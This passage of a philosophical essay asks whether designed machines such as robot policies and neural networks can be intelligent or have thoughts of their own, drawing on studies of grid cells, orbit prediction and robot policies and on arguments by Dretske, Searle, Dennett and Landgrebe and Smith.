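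Psychologists have long treated mental maps as a standard example of animal cognition, and something like one arose here in a network that nobody had designed to form maps. Wijmans and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which animals such as vertebrates and jellyfish developed eyes separately, and suggest that maps may be a natural solution to navigation.

However, the agents formed maps only when they had to. An agent trained in a single building, with the same coordinates every time, memorised the routes. It always reached the goal there but never in a new building. Wijmans and colleagues also found no convincing maps in the memories of agents with a depth camera. They suspect that sight allowed simpler solutions, as the example of the oak tree would lead us to expect.

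### Grid cells

Mammals' brains represent space in a distinctive way, so finding the same code in an artificial network would be especially striking. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire when the animal is at one spot or a few. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots, arranged in a triangular grid across the floor.

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a network to track its position in a simulated square arena, 2.2 metres across, from its speed and turning. After 15 seconds of movement its average error was 16 centimetres, compared with 91 for an untrained network. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units (25.2%) behaved like grid cells, and the proportion was similar when the training was repeated 100 times. Banino and colleagues then built the network into a larger agent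 that had to find goals in simulated mazes. The agent reached the goals more often than an expert human player and took shortcuts as soon as they opened.

DeepMind, where most of the team worked, overstated the result when it announced that the grid-like units had "spontaneously emerged". The researchers had trained the network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and of head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a certain way, so they had supplied part of the brain's code themselves. The grid-like units also appeared only with measures such as randomly silencing half of the layer at every step.

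In 2022 Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete took this objection much further in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position, varying the architecture, the learning method and the form of the position output. Most networks learned to do this to within 10 centimetres. Few had grid-like units, even though the researchers counted a network as having them if a single unit passed the test.

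Networks that reported their position as ordinary coordinates did not develop grids. Most of the networks that did were trained to reproduce target cells with a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition, which real place cells lack. The width the programmer chose for the peak also determined the grid's spacing. In one series of 1,086 runs with closely related targets, only one run produced better grids than the most favourable target had produced, and two runs with the same settings but different random starting values did not.

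Ila Fiete explained in the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) that relaxing any of these requirements on the output usually prevents grid cells from forming, although the network still tracks its position. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues again concluded in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that networks almost never learn grid-like responses unless researchers put them in by other means.

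More recent work has done little to settle the dispute. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports that grid cells and place cells emerged together from every random starting point. But one change to the design reduced the number of grid cells from 58 to 3, and letting the network learn a constant offset for each neuron left none that met the standard criterion. Place cells still appeared under nearly all settings.

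Schaeffer and colleagues argue convincingly that learning to track position does not naturally lead to the brain's way of doing it, but this does not support premise 4. Thousands of their networks accurately tracked their position from their own movements without grid cells. There may be other reasons to deny that this is cognition, but the lack of grid cells is no better a reason than the unfamiliar psychology of Block's Martians.

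### Orbits without gravity

A more troubling possibility is that a network can predict something extremely well without any coherent grasp of it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It had 109 million parameters. Its predictions of where the planets would go next had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.)

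In the 17th century Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, from their elliptical shape. Isaac Newton later explained the shape by a force,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the network had made the same step, Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system and trained it to predict the rest. It did badly.

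They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass, and not on distance. When the researchers instead used a model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered the correct law every time.

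Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to predict moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had tracked enough of the game to predict moves, as they were trained to do.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with the planets to a few design choices. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and only partly succeeded. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that the network would learn to correct small errors, and varied how many past positions it could use.

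When the network was given 100 past positions, its internal activity predicted the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less accurately (about 0.9). When it was given only two, its internal activity predicted the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999) and the dimensions less accurately. So the same kind of network can learn something like Kepler's ellipses or something like Newton's forces, depending on how many past positions it is given.

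The mathematics helps to explain why. Over a short time Δt, the planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term bends the path towards the sun. Two positions give a network very little of the curve to extend, but they are all it needs for this formula, as long as it can work out the acceleration. Liu and colleagues did not tell the network about gravity, but they arranged matters so that gravity was the easiest way to a good score.

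Their result does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues, who tested whether a network would apply the right law to a new task. Finding the force in the network's internal activity is weaker evidence than success on such a task. On the other hand, Newton's law is too high a standard for intelligence in Block's sense, since Kepler did not know it either. The inconsistency is a better reason for doubt, since a network whose predictions follow a different law for each sample doesn't seem to have a settled idea of force.

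### Inside robot policies

Researchers have begun to ask the same questions about the networks that control robots. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) examined OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters. The model had learned to imitate demonstrated movements, and its training did not require it to predict how the scene would change. They recorded its internal activity in 400 episodes of simulated tasks and trained probes on the recordings. A probe is a small program, often just a linear formula, used to read a piece of information out of a network. These probes were trained to predict how the model's encoding of the scene was about to change.

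The best probes had an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 when predicting one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 when predicting thirty steps ahead, depending on the set of tasks. Probes that used only the model's initial encoding of the current picture did worse in every case, so the later processing had made information about the future easier to read. An early version of OpenVLA showed little sign of this information, which suggests that it came with further training.

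Molinari and colleagues call this an internal world model, but the evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. Much of what happens next in these episodes is the robot's own movement. A network that is about to send the arm towards a bowl will contain information that the arm will soon be near the bowl, even if it represents nothing about what would happen if the arm did something else. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information.

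*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested what a policy's internal activity does by changing it. The researchers recorded part of the activity during one task, then wrote the recording over the policy's activity in a different scene with different instructions. The robot should have looked for a cup in the new scene if the recorded activity meant something like "pick up the cup", or repeated the old movement if the activity stood for a fixed path.

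Grant and colleagues tried this on five vision-language-action models and ran more than 420,000 episodes across all their experiments. π0.5, an earlier model from the makers of π0.7, followed the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed its current task in only 2.6%. The effect was about as strong in two other models, but SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 followed the old path in only 52.1% and 57.0% of episodes. The researchers repeated the test with π0.5 on a real robot arm, after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on the wrong block or on nothing.

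This is weak evidence that the robot had no idea what it was reaching for, because Grant and colleagues had overwritten late layers in the part of the network that generates movements. If someone replayed recorded signals in the nerves to a person's arm, the hand would also go to where the cup used to be, and nobody would conclude that the person had no concept of a cup. When the researchers left the network alone, the same robot went to the object in its new position. The experiment mainly shows that the late layers represent locations. The part that handles vision and language selects the goal, and the right edit there made four of the five models pursue the correct goal even without an instruction.

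The researchers' probes could identify the kind of instruction a model had received with over 99% accuracy, but the instruction often had little effect on what the robot did. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Another model, given no instruction, succeeded 96% of the time on a set of tasks where the scene made the goal obvious. So information can be present in a network without guiding its behaviour, which is a reason for caution about results like those of Molinari and colleagues.

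Grant and colleagues also cite other researchers' tests on simulated tasks where such models normally succeed more than 90% of the time. Moving the objects slightly reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero and π0.5's to 38% at best. These robots had evidently learned something much narrower than how to pick things up. The study did not include π0.7, and relying on fixed locations could hardly explain how that model managed in kitchens it had never seen.

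A defender of the method argument could use all this to support a weaker premise, that a process nobody modelled on cognition is *probably* not of the right kind. But the conclusion would then also be only probable, and evidence about what happens inside a particular robot could override it. When the task left no easier option, as with the blind agents, training for performance produced a structure that psychologists would recognise.

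### Does a machine need a brain-like architecture?

Mitchell and Prescott argued in 2023 that human-like cognition needs a brain-like architecture. If this means that a machine must resemble a brain to think the way people do, the claim is plausible. The grid-cell experiments support it on this reading, since few networks developed the brain's code without help from their designers. But it does not support premise 4, because a machine does not have to think the way people do to be intelligent in Block's sense.

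The claim would matter more if it meant that only a brain-like machine could have human mental *abilities*. This has become hard to defend, because transformers are not laid out like brains, and language models built from them have performed at gold-medal level in academic olympiads. The claim might still be true of physical skills, where robots remain well behind people.

Hoffmann and Pfeifer emphasise the body instead, which they hold is an essential part of any form of cognition. If so, the method argument gains little, because robots have bodies. Nagarjuna and Karnam (2026) make a more demanding claim in *The Sensation Modulating Network*, that the whole body is the thinking agent and the brain is one organ within it. They argue that attending to an object depends on being able to actively hold still, which an animal can do because its muscles work in opposed pairs. They complain that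 engineers build a robot's model of the world from outside, for example from camera recordings or an absolute map, whereas an animal builds its own from what its actions change.

The complaint applies to the robots that reached for fixed locations in their workspace. It applies less well to the blind agents, which learned the layout of a building by walking into its walls. Nagarjuna and Karnam say they want to show that their design is possible, not that it is correct, and their simulations address simple questions, such as whether a body can work out how its own parts are connected. If a body of this kind did something that ordinary training could not achieve, that would be evidence for premise 4. At present, the design is one proposed way of building cognition and does not rule out others.

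### Winfield's forecast

In Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, responded to headlines about the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to outsmart people by that year. Winfield argued that this would require "whole new theories" of intelligence, emergence, embodied cognition and development, along with new engineering paradigms. He pointed out that human intelligence includes emotional and social abilities, that bodies and minds have to be designed together, and that people take many years to grow up. Faster computers would not be enough, he argued, just as a large quantity of marble is not enough for a cathedral without a design and the knowledge of how to build it. He also described the ability to learn something and apply it to completely different problems as an elusive goal for robotics and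 AI.

Winfield's forecast has a little over two years left and may well prove correct for robots that have to do everything an adult can, since even the newest ones often fail at chores in unfamiliar homes. But his reasons have held up less well. Language models now solve expert problems in many fields, and π0.7 can transfer a skill such as folding from one robot to another. Engineers achieved both advances largely by training neural networks, an idea from the 1940s, with far more data and computing power, and neither depended on a new theory of intelligence or development.

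Winfield might reasonably reply that training on this scale is itself one of the new engineering paradigms he asked for. It is a strange one by his cathedral analogy, though, because the engineers supply the marble and a way of scoring buildings, while much of the design comes from training. He could also correctly say that nobody has yet built a robot with an adult's social understanding and practical skill, but that doesn't show whether such a robot requires a new theory or just more training of the kind that has worked so far.

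## Whether a designed thing can have thoughts of its own

Some philosophers think a robot can't have thoughts of its own because somebody designed it, and that the method used to build it hardly matters. If they are right, the iCub, whose makers try to model cognition, is no more capable of having its own thoughts than a Roomba, and no future way of building robots would change that.

### Made on purpose

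In 1959 the philosopher Paul Ziff argued in the journal *Analysis* that robots cannot have feelings because they are mechanisms and not living creatures. He appealed to the way we talk: "There could be a broken-down robot but not a dead one" (quoted in Long 1994, *Why Machines Can Neither Think nor Feel*). 岡本 (2018), in *「ロボットの感情」論叢*, points out that the argument does not depend on any particular technology, so better robots cannot refute it. Ziff was writing about feelings, which are separate from thought, but Long defends a version that covers both, arguing that lifeless mechanisms are incapable of genuinely active and purposive behaviour.

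The philosopher J. J. C. Smart replied to Ziff the same year with the example of Adam and Eve. If Genesis were literally true, God would have made them on purpose, and nobody would conclude that they had no feelings.

Putnam (1964) developed this kind of reply in *Robots*. He imagined Oscar, a robot made of quite different stuff from us, whose behavior can be explained by the same psychological states and laws as ours. Some people would say that Oscar only plays back his programmer's wit, as a record plays music. Putnam answered that a robot might start out as helpless as a baby and grow up among people. If it later invented a joke, the programmer would have invented only a system that could one day produce jokes. Block also made this point about machines that learn. Others would say that Oscar has no character of his own because someone could reprogram him. But if a surgeon turned a criminal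 into a good citizen and left him able to learn and change, he would still be a person.

Both arguments against Oscar rest on the premise that he is an artefact whose maker settled his behaviour in advance. Putnam pointed out that people merely happen not to be like this. If we discovered that superintelligent creators had made us and anticipated everything we would ever say, the same arguments would imply that we are not conscious.

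Putnam also reported an argument that Ziff had made in conversation. If something in the garden looks and grows like a flower but turns out to be full of gears and tiny furnaces, we call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Ziff concluded that structure rather than behaviour decides whether a thing is alive, and that only living things can be conscious. Putnam replied with two androids that have the same psychology and the same program, one made of something like protoplasm and the other of hardware. On Ziff's argument, we might have to call the first conscious and the second a machine, which Putnam found dogmatic. He thought the question of whether robots like Oscar are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery", and that we should decide in their favour. Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper at the time, thought him "too ready to give robots the vote".

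Albritton's caution is sensible about today's robots, since none of them has a human psychology. Putnam's conclusion suits consciousness better than thought. It seems we could discover whether something inside a robot stands for a cup, and whether that is why its arm reaches out. The more careful arguments against designed things having thoughts of their own address these two questions.

### Original and derived meaning

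A blue line on a map means a river because mapmakers use blue for rivers and readers know that they do. If everyone forgot this convention, the line would mean nothing. The line has derived meaning, which is meaning that something has only because its makers or users give it. A walker's thought that there is a river ahead does not seem to need anyone else to interpret it. It has original meaning, which is meaning for the walker herself.

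A thermostat is a less clear case. Many older ones contain a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch and turns on the furnace. The strip responds to temperature whether or not anyone looks at it, whereas the map's ink does not respond to rivers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if you hold dry ice next to the sensor, we say that the thermostat takes the room to be colder than it is. But the strip has bent just as physics requires. The result counts as a mistake only because people installed the thermostat to measure the room's temperature, not the strip's.

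The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that a thermostat does not really have a goal. We could say that it tries to keep the room close to 68 degrees, but we could equally say that its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70. Bennett thinks we should stop attributing a goal to something when one physical description explains everything the goal did. It is much harder to find such a description for a robot that swerves around a chair, reaches for an object on the floor, misses, and tries again from another angle.

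Scientists often use the word "representations" for internal states that stand for something. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how different fields use the word, allows for representations in artificial agents as well as biological ones. It is harder to explain how a state could have a meaning for the system it is in. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that derived meaning, which comes from the people who interpret a system, doesn't help explain this. In an essay quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III*, he recalled trying as a boy to make fudge by melting fudge. Explaining a machine's thoughts by its interpreters' thoughts would be like making "one person's candy out of another person's candy".

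### Dretske's argument

Dretske (1993), in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, gave the most careful argument that design hinders intelligence. It has three steps.

1. Behaviour is intelligent only if what the agent thinks explains it.
2. In a wired-up machine, an internal state causes an action because a designer connected the two for the designer's own purposes.
3. So what the state means to the machine, if it means anything, does not explain the action.

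Therefore the machine's behaviour is not intelligent.

Dretske meant intelligence in roughly Block's sense. According to the reading notes in jzhao.xyz's *Intelligence as a measure of information conversation ratio*, he compared it to money, which almost everyone has some of, rather than wealth, which only people with more than average have. He also required that a thought help produce the behavior for it to count as intelligent. If a man faints just as he is thinking that he ought to duck, his head goes down, but he has not ducked intelligently, because the thought did not cause the movement.

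Step 2 relies on a distinction between two kinds of cause, which *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis 2021) applies to robots. A triggering cause explains why something happens now, and a structuring cause explains why that trigger has that effect. With a thermostat, the falling temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the electrician, who ran a wire from the switch to the furnace because she knew that the strip bends when the room is cold. Her knowledge explains why the bent strip turns on the furnace. Even if the bent strip meant "cold" to the thermostat, that meaning would not help explain this. Dretske's argument therefore does not need to show that machines have no thoughts.

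Dretske thought that learning could give a thought a role in explaining behavior. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) sets out his theory as three conditions. An internal state must correlate with some feature of the surroundings, the system must learn to act in a certain way when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird has a visual state that occurs when there are red pellets in front of it. It pecks at a few, finds that they taste good, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. The connection between the state and the pecking formed because the state correlates with red pellets, not because someone wired it in, so what the state indicates helps explain why the bird pecks.

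Butlin reports that Dretske nevertheless concluded that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial is. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had mentioned learning in artificial networks in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A letter that Dennett quotes in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) suggests a milder view. Dretske wrote that we could in principle create an artefact that acquired original meaning, but not one that had it "at the moment of creation". If that is what he meant, people can build a robot that later becomes intelligent through learning.

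On Dretske's theory, a state gets its meaning during a learning period and can be mistaken only afterwards. Dennett reports an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor that nothing marks the end of this period. Dennett adds the example of the cuckoo chick, which tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest soon after hatching, before it has had time to learn to do so. Dretske accepted that unlearned behaviour of this kind does not come from beliefs. But Dennett asks why, if a lifetime of trial and error can give a state meaning, the trial and error of natural selection over many generations can't do the same.

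Butlin defends the requirement by arguing that without it, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. He admits that a full justification would need more than this. He also accepts a strange consequence of his historical view, which is that a perfect copy of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first.

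### States that acquire a meaning later

In *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), Paul McNamara replied to Dretske by distinguishing two ways a system can come to have a representation. It can acquire a state that represents something, or a state it already has can come to represent something. Makers could load a machine with states that are "destined" to acquire particular meanings, and those meanings could then affect what the machine does.

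Suppose a kitchen robot leaves the factory with a state that switches on when the robot sees something small, round and red, but that is not yet connected to any movement. The makers know that the robot will encounter tomatoes and that its learning program will soon connect the state to a gentle grip. They chose the state and predicted what it would come to mean, but the state got that meaning from the robot's experience with tomatoes. Parents who show a baby a picture book can also predict some of what the baby will learn, and the baby's thoughts are still its own.

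McNamara's reply preserves much of what AI researchers hoped for, though not the idea that a machine could think as soon as someone switches it on. It also shows that the maker's foresight is not the problem, because what matters on Dretske's own theory is whether the meaning of the state helps to explain the action.

### A robot that learned from recordings

Policies like π0.7, which learn from recordings and then stay fixed while they work, fall between the thermostat and the bird. Suppose training produced a pattern of activity that occurs when the cameras show a cup and makes the gripper close around it. Does the pattern mean "cup" to the robot, and does that meaning explain why the gripper closes?

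By Dretske's three conditions, the answer to both questions seems to be yes. Butlin shows this with AlexNet, a 2012 network that learned to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Training tended to preserve settings that linked its "panda" pattern to the label "panda", because the pattern correlated with pictures of pandas. In the same way, the robot's training preserved a link between the cup pattern and the grip because the pattern correlated with cups. The engineers wanted the robot to pick up cups, but none of them wired that pattern to the gripper, and they probably don't know which pattern it is. So step 2 of Dretske's argument is not true of this robot.

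A defender could point out that the engineers chose the recordings and the measure of success, but that doesn't show that their purposes explain everything. A woman who trains her dog to fetch slippers also chooses the lessons and the rewards. Her purposes explain why she trained the dog, but it comes back with slippers and not a shoe because of what it learned about slippers.

Even if the network is fixed after training, the link still exists because of what the pattern occurred with during training. Butlin likewise holds that a system trained by rewards is still an agent after its makers stop it from learning. Copying is harder to account for, because if a company puts the same network into a thousand robots, most of those robots have never learned anything. But they differ from the copy in the swamp, because the original training explains why their states lead to their movements. McNamara's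 idea also helps here, since the makers can predict what role each copy's initial states will play in its new kitchen. But a fixed network cannot form new links there, so any new meaning its states acquire will not explain the links it already has.

Butlin himself thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, because AlexNet meets them and is plainly not an agent. He adds that the learning must be sensitive to what actions lead to. Reinforcement learning often meets this condition by correcting its estimates with the formula

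R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the program expects if it takes action a in situation s. R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ again discounts later rewards. Suppose a robot gets no reward for opening the fridge and a reward of 1 for taking out the milk. Once the program has learned to expect that 1, and if γ is 0.9 and its estimate for opening the fridge is still 0, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The program therefore raises its estimate for opening the fridge, purely because of what comes next.

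A network trained only to imitate would open the fridge because the people in the recordings did. During training, its outputs don't affect the next picture it receives. Butlin concludes that a perfect imitator of this kind is not an agent, even if it behaves exactly like a robot that is one. By this standard, the walking robots trained in simulation do better than π0.7, but the standard is not easy to apply to π0.7 because the quality ratings in its training data gave it some indirect information about results. Butlin's extra condition is for agency, so a network could fail it and still have states that represent cups.

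### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, however much training has improved the program. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He uses the book to choose which characters to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle knows no Chinese, and he learns none by following the rules. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either. In his view, a program manipulates symbols by rules about their shapes, or syntax, and these rules do not determine what the symbols mean.

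One reply was to put the computer in a robot. With a camera and arms, its symbol for a cup would have a regular connection with actual cups. Searle answered that anyone who says this has conceded that handling symbols is not enough, because they have added a connection with the world. He also argued that this connection would not produce understanding. If he were inside the robot's head, some of the characters would come from the camera and others would move the arms, but he would not know that and would still be matching shapes.

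A defender of robots can easily make this concession, because a robot was never only a program. Searle's other argument is less convincing. He imagines himself in the robot's head, doing the work of a processor, but his not understanding does not show that the robot doesn't understand. Searle had answered a similar objection to the original room by saying that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him. To do the same with the robot, he would have to take over its connections with the world too. He would see a cup whenever a certain character came to mind, and use another character to reach for it. It is hard to believe that after a few weeks of this he would have no idea what the characters meant.

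The example is also misleading about scale. π0.7's larger network multiplies by most of its roughly four billion parameters at least once for every vector it processes. At one multiplication a second, Searle would need about a century for a single vector, and each camera image produces many. Our sense that nothing in the room understands may be unreliable when the room is so different from anything we have encountered.

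In the same paper, Searle accepted that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's notes, Dretske also granted Searle's point about symbols but treated it as an engineering problem. He asked what else a symbol needs in order to mean something to the system that uses it, and he thought the answer was the right kind of learning.

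### Bishop on computation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl blamed the mistakes of neural networks on their reliance on association, and wanted machines that reason about causes. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, thinks that this would not help because "AI machinery (qua computation) cannot understand anything at all". He draws on the Chinese room and an argument he calls "dancing with pixies". With enough ingenuity, someone could interpret the changing states of almost any object, even a rock, as the steps of a given program. Bishop argues that if running the program were enough for conscious experience, there would be conscious experience everywhere.

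A robot's program controls what the robot does, so it is not just one of many ways of looking at the robot. If the camera had shown the cup on the left, the calculation would have been different and the arm would have gone left. Someone who reads a program into a rock after the fact has no reason to expect the rock to respond to changed circumstances in this way.

Bishop has a further argument about neural networks. They represent things as points in a space, where the distance between any two can be measured, and he doubts that most things in the world are related like that. He asks what the natural order of "banana" and "door" is. There probably isn't one, but a network can work without one because it can give each word thousands of coordinates, so that "banana" is close to "mango" in some respects and to "yellow" in others. Language models work this way, and they have got much further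 with language than Bishop's argument would suggest.

Bishop also wrote that there had been almost no progress towards machines that genuinely understand, which he explained as applying knowledge from one domain in another. By that definition, computers can have some understanding, as π0.7's transfer of shirt folding to another robot shows. If understanding is something more, neither this progress nor the lack of it before 2021 is evidence about whether Bishop was right.

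The words "qua computation" also make the claim narrower than Bishop intends. Dretske could agree that computation alone never understands anything, because on his theory a state's meaning comes from how its connections formed. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue similarly in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that what a network's states mean depends on its environment and the society around it, not on the details of its programming.

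### The coin machine and the sleeper

Dennett attacked the distinction between original and derived meaning. He described an American drinks machine with a device that accepts quarters. When a quarter goes in, the device enters a state we can call Q. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into state Q, and we call that a mistake. If somebody moves the machine to Panama, the device will accept quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 without any adjustment, because they were struck from the same stock as American quarters. If the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine for this purpose, state Q now means that a quarter-balboa has gone in, and an American quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

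Fodor and Searle could accept this as a clear case of derived meaning. Dennett thinks that people are more sophisticated versions of the same thing. To make this plausible, he asked readers to imagine wanting to sleep until the year 2401. The capsule that keeps them alive needs energy and protection for four centuries, so they build a giant robot to carry it. With nobody awake to steer, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. It may have to compete or form alliances with other robots that are protecting other sleepers. It could spend a century on a project of its own, or another robot could persuade it to abandon its mission.

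If artefacts have only derived meaning, this robot behaves as if it were planning and deciding but does neither. But Richard Dawkins, in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), had described animals as survival machines for their genes. Like the sleeper, genes cannot act quickly in their own interests, and bodies and brains that evolved by natural selection do it for them. Dennett concluded that if the robot's meaning is derived from the sleeper's, ours is derived from our genes'.

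This step is weaker than it looks, because the blue line on the map gets its meaning from people who already have thoughts about rivers, whereas genes have no thoughts to pass on. Dennett himself writes that genes "could not be more stupid", and he finds no representation at all in natural selection. So our thoughts cannot have got their meaning from genes the way the line got its meaning from mapmakers.

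Dennett needs a wider sense of "derived", in which a state's meaning is derived if it depends on what some process selected that state to do. The meaning of our own mental states may well be derived in that sense, but we still think, so derived meaning does not prevent thought. In the narrower sense, the meaning of our states is original, and a process without thoughts produced it, just as natural selection produced cognition without a model. Neither sense supports a rule that designed things cannot have thoughts.

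A frog will snap at a lead pellet as readily as at a fly, so the signal from its eye could mean "fly" or only "small dark moving thing". Dennett thinks that we can choose between these meanings only by asking what the signal is for, and that where two answers are equally good, there is no further fact about what it means. He applies this conclusion, which many people will find hard to accept, to human thoughts as well. Fodor wanted a firmer account. He suggested that a thought of a horse means *horse*, even when a cow sets it off, because cows would not set it off unless horses did, whereas horses would set it off even if cows did not. Dennett doubts that this works. Even if it does, it does not depend on whether anyone made the thinker, so it is not obvious why Fodor should exclude robots.

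As with the frog, it may be unclear what a robot's internal pattern stands for. If a cup is always in the same place during training, the same pattern accompanies both the cup and the place. Moving the cup would help to settle which one the pattern stands for. If the robot reaches for the old place, it was probably tracking the place, whatever its engineers intended. If it follows the cup, and tries again when it misses, there is a reason to call the miss a mistake, and that reason does not depend on the engineers.

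Engineers, unlike genes, have thoughts, so a defender of the distinction can still argue that a robot's states might have only the meanings its engineers gave them. This is a better reply than denying the comparison with evolution. But a state can have more than one source of meaning. An engineer may read a pattern on a screen as "cup" while the robot uses the same pattern to find the cup. Shepherds bred border collies for their own purposes, and collies have the urge to circle a flock largely because shepherds wanted it. Yet hardly anyone concludes that the dogs have no thoughts about the sheep. Someone could object that dogs are alive, but that objection no longer concerns design.

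## Whether only living things can be intelligent

Some people think that robots, unlike dogs, cannot be intelligent because they are not alive. They go further than defenders of the method argument, who have no objection to a machine that models cognition well. *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) claims that no model could be good enough. Supporters of the enactive view hold that even a perfect model would lack the stake in its own survival that every living thing has. On either view, improving the iCub's model of a child would not bring it any closer to intelligence.

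### A formula and a definition

Jobst Landgrebe is an AI entrepreneur and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They begin by rejecting a definition of intelligence from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, Υ(π) is its intelligence, and each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a board game. Σ is the sum over all the environments considered. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves an environment's weight for every extra digit in that program.

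Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one that takes two digits to describe and a harder one that takes five. Real environments would take far more. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that expects a reward of 1 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the harder one scores 0.25 + 0.006, or about 0.256. An agent that expects 0.6 and 1 scores 0.15 + 0.031, or about 0.181. The first agent counts as more intelligent, although the second collects more reward on average.

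Landgrebe and Smith object that the formula cannot describe even an insect. They say it assumes a static environment, so it cannot cover a predator following its prey from place to place, and that its step-by-step total of rewards does not resemble the erratic rewards of a fruit fly's life. This is partly a misreading. Hutter's scheme fixes the program that generates the environment, but the environment itself can change, much as a chessboard changes while the rules stay fixed. The program takes the agent's actions as input and can give rewards erratically. A better objection is that the formula measures only success, so a machine that looked up every answer could score well.

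Landgrebe and Smith prefer a definition that they take from Rodney Brooks. An agent is intelligent if it can move around in a changing environment and sense its surroundings well enough "to achieve the necessary maintenance of life and reproduction". Brooks was originally describing the ability on which he thought the rest of intelligence depends. Taken literally as a definition, his words exclude every robot that cannot reproduce, but they also exclude most worker ants, and Landgrebe and Smith want ants to qualify. Brooks himself thought machines could do much more than ants. *Genes, affect, and reason* (Moss 2016) quotes his view that people are machines, so a machine of "silicon and steel" could in principle have genuine emotions and consciousness.

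In practice, Landgrebe and Smith ask whether a machine can cope with places like a city street or a shopping mall. This test is close to Albus's sense of intelligence, acting appropriately in an uncertain environment, rather than Block's, which requires thought. A machine's performance is therefore direct evidence for or against Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion.

### Logic systems and complex systems

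Landgrebe and Smith divide the world into logic systems and complex systems. A logic system, such as a steam engine, has a fixed set of variables, is ergodic, and works the same way everywhere. They put everything that engineers build into this class, including neural networks, because every network is an algorithm, however long. Complex systems, which include the weather, conversations and all living things, acquire new variables, as a child does when it learns to swim. They are not ergodic, and their behaviour changes with context, as a housefly's does when it gets stuck behind a window.

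A system is ergodic if watching one copy for long enough tells you the same as looking at many copies at once. Rolling one die 6,000 times gives about 1,000 sixes, and so does rolling 6,000 dice once. Landgrebe and Smith say that, in the long run, an ergodic system spends time in each region of its possible states in proportion to the region's size. Their example of a non-ergodic system is a group of children in a playground, where patterns form but can change at any moment and for any number of reasons.

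The inference to impossibility goes as follows.

1. An intelligent agent has to cope with surroundings that complex systems produce.
2. Engineers can build such an agent only from a mathematical model, which they either write themselves or obtain by training a network.
3. A model has a fixed set of variables, but complex systems keep producing new ones.
4. Complex systems are not ergodic, so no recording of their behaviour is a representative sample to train on.

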